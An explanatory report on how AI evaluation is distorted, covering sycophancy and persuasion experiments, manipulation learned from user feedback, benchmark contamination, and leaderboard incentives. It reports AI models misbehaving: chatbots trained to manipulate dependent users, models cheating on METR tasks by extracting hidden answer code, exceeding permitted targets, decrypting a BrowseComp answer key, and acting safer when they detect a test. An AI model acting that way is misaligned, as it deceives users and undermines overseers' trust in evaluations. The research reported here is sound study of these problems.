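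The reweighting formula helps explain why feedback from the other 98% of users offered so little protection. Training changes the odds of an answer separately for each prompt. If a prompt shows that the user is dependent on the chatbot, the model can learn a harmful response to that prompt and a different response to everyone else's, and the majority's feedback never counts against the harmful one. An A/B test would barely show the change, because overall approval would rise by only two percentage points even if every exploitable user switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up.

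The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce manipulation but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulation made targeting easier than it would be in practice. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to write backgrounds implying that the exploitable users were gullible or over-dependent and the others independent. Real people don't give such clear signals. The researchers also chose settings where they expected trouble, and they concede that their setup for advice about harmful actions was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small minority, but not how often commercial training produces this behavior.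 This finding is a good reason for developers to report test results separately for vulnerable users.

### Advice after an argument

Experiments with real people suggest that sycophancy appeals to more than an unusual minority. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took their side 51% of the time on average.

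The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the researchers' regression estimates of how much the sycophantic version changed each rating, in points on a seven-point scale.

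| Participants' ratings | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who received sycophantic responses were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things, by 28%, 21% and 10% in relative terms. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet participants rated the sycophantic responses as 9–15% better. A developer choosing between the two versions by ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to make amends.

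The last row suggests a problem with OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. If people intend to return to a chatbot because it takes their side, optimizing for return visits will reward sycophancy too. But participants stated that intention right after the exchange, and they might feel differently a month later if a friend still isn't speaking to them.

There was no neutral group, because when Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. The figures therefore combine the effects of endorsement and criticism, and can't show how far either moved people from where they started. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, but participants were responding to a quarrel that wasn't theirs.

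A warmer tone made no significant difference to participants' judgements when the verdict stayed the same. But in the warmth-training experiments, the models' answers became less accurate. These results suggest that the content of a warm answer matters more than its warmth, and that developers have to check whether the content has changed.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-5 scored higher on tests of mathematics, coding and science, but many users found it cold and asked for the old model back. Some mourned GPT-4o as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and soon made GPT-5 warmer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to offer a mode optimised for well-being. They note in *Position* that users complained first about excessive affirmation and then about coldness.

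The users who complained about sycophancy may not have been the ones who liked it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, dated July to December 2025. Many people were irritated by constant praise, and one accused GPT-4o of convincing people that they were geniuses. Another complained that GPT-5 agreed with everything and made their health anxiety worse. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirming answers and valued the support. Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to sycophancy, so we can't tell from their sample what most users thought.

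GPT-5 took first place on Arena's text ranking when it launched, so the protest doesn't prove that most people preferred GPT-4o. A model can win blind comparisons and still disappoint people who are attached to its predecessor, because a vote on two anonymous answers doesn't measure the loss of a familiar personality. For someone who used GPT-4o mainly for company, that loss made the product worse, and a higher score in mathematics did not make up for it.

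OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The figure suggests that attachment to the model was not widespread, but it understates demand because it is a percentage of all users, including free users who could not choose the model. It also does not distinguish devoted users from those who had never changed the setting.

### Whether sycophancy tests penalise tact

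Developers who respond to sycophancy by making models colder may lose a useful quality that psychologists call "conversational receptiveness", which is language that shows a willingness to consider someone's view, even while disagreeing with it. For example, "I can see why you want something stronger, but don't drink the sachet yet" is receptive without conceding anything. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that some popular tests encourage developers to make models colder. Several tests count validation, indirectness or positivity as signs of sycophancy, but these are also features of receptive speech.

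Using posts from the same Reddit forum, Isley and colleagues studied replies that told the poster they were in the wrong. The replies' sycophancy scores had a correlation of 0.64 with their receptiveness. The researchers then had a model rewrite human replies to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

Next, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites that kept the same verdict. They rated the rewrites of replies written by people 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was slightly stronger among participants who agreed that the poster was at fault, so sympathy for the poster doesn't fully explain it. Rewriting replies by AI models, which were usually tactful already, added only 0.13 points.

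This is a sound objection to tests that score tone, but it does little to weaken the main findings of Cheng and colleagues, who counted how often a model endorsed what the user had done. The objection also relies on approval, since participants liked the receptive replies and predicted that others would listen to them. Nobody measured whether the posters listened or apologised, though earlier research on conversations between people makes it plausible that they would.

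Isley and colleagues propose testing whether a model's verdict changes when the user, rather than a neutral narrator, describes the same dispute. A score of 0.5 means no overall shift, and a higher score means the model judges the user more leniently. Three leading models from 2026 scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so on this measure they did not defer to the user. The test would miss a model that was too lenient with everybody, because its verdict would be the same both times.

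Instructing two of the models to be more receptive also made them more deferential, raising Claude Sonnet 5's deference score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models chose an answer first and then rewrote it in a more receptive style, they still became much more receptive, but their deference scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. A developer could use the same order in training, fixing the answer first and using users' preferences only to choose the wording.

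## Is persuasiveness a sign of progress?

The people who preferred receptive replies also predicted that the poster would be more likely to listen to those replies. Testing such a prediction requires measuring the listener's opinion. Researchers have done this with tens of thousands of people, mostly on political questions, and found that chatbots can be more persuasive in writing than skilled humans. This is a gain in capability, but several of the changes that make a model more persuasive also make it less accurate, so a persuasion score is a poor measure of overall progress.

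### How researchers measure a change of mind

Two of the largest studies come from overlapping teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. They are Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In both, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to a persuasive conversation or a control group, then asked them to rate their agreement again.

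As in the cold-medicine example, the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Without a control group, the researchers couldn't tell whether people changed their ratings because of the arguments or just because they had spent ten minutes thinking. In the 2026 study, the control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Adjusting for the first rating makes the estimate more precise, because people's opinions usually differ from each other far more than one conversation changes them. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment improves precision as much as nearly tripling the number of participants.

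Someone might also change their rating out of politeness, or change their mind only briefly. To check for this, researchers contact people again weeks or months later, or measure behaviour that requires some sacrifice, such as giving money away.

People can like a message without changing their minds, as with the user who was already sure that the sachet was safe. How much a message changes people's views depends partly on what they believed before. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study, the average effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

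Changing someone's opinion doesn't guarantee a change in their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which they found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. Conversations full of information worked well for changing attitudes but were less effective at getting people to take political action.

### Scale, training, prompts and personal data

The 2025 study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

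Hackenburg and colleagues separated the effects on persuasiveness of a model's scale, its post-training (everything a developer does after the model has learned to predict text), its prompt and its knowledge of the user. They also used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
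| Ten times more computation in training | +1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if they had the same post-training |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| The same, commercial models | +0.6 points | – |
| Training to imitate persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
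| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 points | −10 to −16 points for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, compared with all other prompts |
| Information about the user | +0.4 points | – |

Personalisation had the smallest significant effect in the table, although it is the form of AI persuasion that people have worried about most. No version added more than a point, even when the model had information on the user's age, politics and reasons for their view.

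The figure for scale combines all the models. Among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, ten times more computation added 1.8 points. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.2 to 1.9. Differences in post-training could easily hide an effect of scale in the second group.

### Why a persuasion score says little about general ability

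The two versions of GPT-4o are the clearest example of post-training increasing persuasiveness more than scale does. They were about the same size, yet the newer one was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. A tenfold increase in scale would have added less than half as much persuasiveness as GPT-4o gained from new post-training.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, moved people by about 6 points on its own and about 9 when a reward model chose its replies. With the reward model, it was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much computation to train. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, choosing from at least 12 replies at each turn, so the whole system was not small. Someone with modest resources might build a cheaper reward model, but the experiment didn't include one.

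A high persuasion score may therefore reflect what a developer trained the model to do more than how capable it is. This also matters for safety testing, because a low score for a model as released doesn't show how persuasive it could become if someone else trained it further or used a reward model to choose among its responses.

### More claims, more of them false

The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims in a conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, which is roughly six or seven false claims. The average was 5.6 claims with 16.0% inaccurate, or roughly one false claim.

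The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of persuasion. That is plausible, but the test was fairly weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

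The accuracy figures also depend on an AI fact-checker. Its ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers, but the professionals checked only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 study covers four preregistered experiments, in which a person or an AI tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers didn't tell these people which they were talking to. Effects in the table are in points on the attitude scale, except in the last row.

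| Experiment | Human opponents | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 18 professional canvassers, asking for donations | 6.6p of £1 | 14.7p of £1 |

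The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, they practised against the AI, saw how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and could look up what the AI would have said instead. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 points after it. Their own performance improved by 1.0 point, which was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

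The second experiment also tested the AI with shorter, slower replies. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, compared with 54 words in 95 seconds for the debaters. Under the new limits, its replies averaged 55 words and took an average of 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points. The number of factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment.

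So the AI seems to have won mainly by delivering more information, rather than through greater rhetorical skill than the debaters. The constraint changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The chat interface may also have exaggerated the normal gap, since it blocked copying and pasting and stopped the humans from typing while they waited for a reply. All the conversations were also in writing, and an AI that had to speak could not deliver 294 words in a second.

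Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' ratings would therefore have been little help in finding the AI systems that misinformed them.

### Donations, and opinions ten months later

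In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by 6.6p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give something and got larger gifts from those who gave.

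This is better evidence than a rating, because the participants gave up real money. But they had only just received it and could lose at most £1. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered them a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Changes in opinion lasted slightly better. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's remaining effect is unlikely to be mere politeness, since it survived for months, but the effect measured straight after the conversation was almost seven times as large.

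### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

The models in those experiments were told to persuade. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience while telling them to stay truthful. It used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories.

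GPT-4o-mini simulated the audiences by playing 20 characters, each of whom read two messages and chose one. The trained model learned to imitate the winning messages and, in the version shown here, also to predict the characters' reasons. GPT-4o then checked each message against its source. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain | Deceptive messages before → after |
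|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, but usually from a low base. The study's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, where the increase was about three posts in 100, and the abstract omits that Llama's posts became more truthful. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, although those figures come from two different training methods.

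For example, after training, one model described a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so an invented detail could win them over without penalty. The human evaluators whom RLHF-trained models misled had a similar problem, though they could do some checking.

El and Zou tested one of the trained models on real people, who picked its product descriptions over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the appeal wasn't limited to GPT-4o-mini. But nobody bought anything. Participants chose the pitch more likely to make them buy, which is closer to an Arena vote than to a persuasion experiment with a control group. The study is good evidence that training on an audience's choices can increase deception when the audience can't check the facts, but it provides little evidence of how much deception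 would increase in a real market, where customers return products and leave reviews.

### When more persuasive models help people find the truth

Persuasion would be less worrying if true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded unsure people equally well of true and false answers. Arguments for false answers worked less well on people who were already confident of the truth, but few people were. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. In one experiment that compared models with human persuaders, arguing for the truth also helped the models less than it helped the humans.

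An opponent can change this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions about short science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In a debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

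| What the judge had | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models debating | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mostly through best-of-$n$ sampling, in which another model picked the argument it rated most likely to convince a judge. With an AI judge, verdicts became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

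The consultant's result follows from the set-up, in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. If it became so persuasive that it always won, the judge would be right exactly half the time. In a debate between two copies of the same model, both sides have the same general persuasive skill, so the judge's accuracy depends on how much easier it is to argue for the truth. On the Elo scale, which Arena also uses, a 200-point lead for the truthful side means the judge is right 76% of the time. In the experiments, this lead grew as the models became more persuasive overall, so optimising for the judge's approval made the judge right more often.

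That depends on several conditions. The debaters were equally skilled, every question had a definite answer, and a tool checked whether their quotations were in the story. Without the tool, Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The models had also been trained with RLHF, which may have made them worse at lying than a deliberately deceptive model would be. The trend with rising persuasiveness was measured using AI judges, although human judges also did better with debates than with consultants.

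Most persuasion outside the laboratory is more like consultancy than debate. The chatbots in the political experiments argued for an assigned position with nobody to contradict them, and many political questions have no correct answer for a judge to find. A developer could reasonably count persuasiveness as progress in a model built for supervised debates, but in a chatbot that someone consults alone, it also makes the user more likely to believe the chatbot's mistakes.

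### How OpenAI classifies persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The company removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet the criteria for a tracked risk in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Such a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means the harm could not be done in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI says that many of the risks of persuasion need society-wide solutions, and it supports an industry standard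 and state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now handles persuasion risks outside the framework. It relies on the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, and it restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates misuse such as covert influence operations.

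Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's argument entirely unpersuasive.

OpenAI doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails. Measurability can hardly be one of them, since later experiments have measured persuasion precisely. An AI that out-argues champion debaters within seconds also looks fairly new. OpenAI's case is strongest on severity, because nobody has shown how a 13-point change of opinion that mostly fades within ten months would lead to thousands of deaths. But defining severity by deaths or dollars leaves out harms like a swung election, which could be very serious.

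OpenAI still classifies the risk in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation among its risk tiers, along with cyber offence and loss of control.

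## Are capability benchmarks harder to game?

Capability benchmarks are safer than votes in one important way, because flattery and bold text don't raise a model's score on a test with an answer key. But a score can still rise without any gain in ability if the test questions get into the training data, the tests that check the answers are faulty, the developer trains for one benchmark's style of question, or the model exploits the scoring. Developers can also release whichever of many versions scored highest, as they do with private variants on Arena.

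### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its problems and the programmers' original fixes are public, and developers train models on the same code.

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that experts had checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem and find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

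GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score had risen by slightly less than that over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 31 GPT-5.2 solved from memory, so nobody can subtract the effect of contamination from its score.

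Deleting exact copies of benchmark questions from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem of contamination. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) cites studies in which training on rephrased or translated questions also inflated scores. Contamination is also hard to detect. A review of 55 studies, cited by Landgrebe and Smith, concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable.

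Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes it harder to game, provided that developers don't have them. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had only a verbal agreement with its producer, Epoch AI, not to train on it. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept the agreement, but this is not evidence that OpenAI broke it.

Scores can leak information even when the questions are secret. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker submits many systems, each of which randomly picks one of two existing models to answer each question. The attacker then uses the returned scores to combine these choices into a final system, which can climb the leaderboard by fitting those particular questions, although neither model has improved.

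### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI's February post also reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3, an older model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- **Tests that were too strict (35.5%).** One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A correct fix that used another name would fail.
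- **Tests that checked for extra work (18.8%).** One original fix had solved three separate issues. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If all of those were unsolvable and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above 80.9%. The audit was also likely to miss problems with the opposite fault, where tests accept wrong fixes, because models tend to pass those.

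OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Problems reviewed in depth | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
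| Judged faulty | About 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Best score | 80.9% | 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier |

A model that scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro must have passed at least 105 of the 249 problems, because passing all the others would give it only 66%. For about 69 problems, or 9.4% of the set, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 problems despite an unfair test or a misleading description. It may have guessed well from the surrounding code or remembered the original fix. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro in February, though less than in SWE-bench Verified.

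OpenAI has a stake in the results because it sells coding models that compete on these benchmarks, and it used its own model to look for contamination in its rivals' models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that companies can gain by influencing which abilities a benchmark covers and when its maintainers retire unfavourable questions. Still, OpenAI reported contamination in its own model and retracted its own advice. Anyone can check the published examples, such as the test that requires an unmentioned function name, but the overall percentages are harder to verify without repeating the review.

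### Training for one kind of test

A developer can also raise a score without seeing the test questions, by training on thousands of practice problems in the same style. Benchmark rules often don't forbid this. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares this kind of training to election manipulation. Each dataset in a combined benchmark corresponds to a voter, and a developer with a limited budget chooses which datasets to train on so that its model ranks first.

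Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse what competing developers would do. In their model, developer $i$ receives

$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

where $R$ is the reward for its place in the ranking, $e_i$ is how much it trains for the benchmark and $c$ is the cost of that training. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could do better by changing only its own training.

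Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and B could overtake A with $1 million of benchmark training. If neither developer trains on the benchmark, B's developer gains by starting. A's developer should then train too, and because A is stronger, it can retake the lead for no more than B's developer spent. B's developer has then wasted its money and would do better to stop. But once it stops, A's developer has no reason to keep paying, and if A's developer stops too, B's developer again gains by training.

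Chen and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium exists, nobody trains for the benchmark and the models rank in order of ability. They say in the abstract that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but their proof applies only when at least one developer can overtake the model above it for less than the higher place is worth. This condition is plausible when scores are close, as on a saturated test.

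*Gaperon* (2025) models contamination with a reward that depends on a developer's lead over the average rather than its rank. If the benefits of contamination are large enough relative to its drawbacks, all the developers can settle on the same level of it, leaving them with the drawbacks but no advantage over each other.

Chen and colleagues study a remedy in which the evaluator gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's kind of task before testing it. Because this training has diminishing returns, models already prepared for the benchmark gain little from it, while unprepared models catch up. Developers then have to train their models for much longer to change the ranking.

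The researchers estimated how much longer one model would have to train to overtake another, using five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared preparation, 18 training steps, or 144 examples, would be enough. If every model had first trained for 3,000 steps, it would take 384,668 steps. That last figure comes from extending fitted curves more than a hundred times beyond the training they plotted, so its exact size means little, but the curves would have to be very different for a small amount of training to be enough.

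In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same preparation before testing them on 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without this preparation and about 88% of the time with it (both figures are converted from the paper's rank correlations). This suggests that uneven preparation caused much of the disagreement between benchmarks.

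However, the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and all were open. An evaluator would need the developer's permission to train a closed model in this way. Many benchmarks also provide no training examples, though *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version of the method that doesn't need them. The method also measures how good a model could become with training, while someone who uses a chatbot as released needs to know how good it is already.

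### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

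| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's result substantially. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are left out and 70% if they count as success. The model falls short of a 50% success threshold only under the first rule.

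None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

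METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. More recently, OpenAI tested for a related tendency, whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the developer's own test of one kind of rule-breaking and doesn't provide a corrected task length for either model.

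### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a task. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores them partly on how few actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses at different levels of reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
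|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that the developer designed. Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than without it at the highest.

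OpenAI had argued for these features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the model had to work out the game again after every action and eventually could no longer see its earlier moves. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its products do use these features, so the adapter is probably closer to what customers get.

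Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still far higher than Sol.

Strands Agents claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a supplier's claim about its own product, and the two scores may not cover the same games. If the claim holds up, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate these two models when each has a good harness, even though their Standard scores are far apart.

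### When a model recognises the test

A fixed benchmark is useful only if a model behaves during the test as it would in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to say whether 746 transcripts came from tests or real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

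This measures whether models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Other experiments suggest they sometimes act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. A model could therefore look safer in a test than it is. OpenAI's 0% result for Astra could have the same weakness.

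A model that recognises it is taking a capability test might deliberately underperform or look for the answer key. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes how the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and decrypted the answers.

Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions in its highest-scoring set-up and reran those problems with the leaks removed. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The correction worked because Anthropic could see how the model had reached its answers. A model that underperformed on purpose might leave much less evidence.

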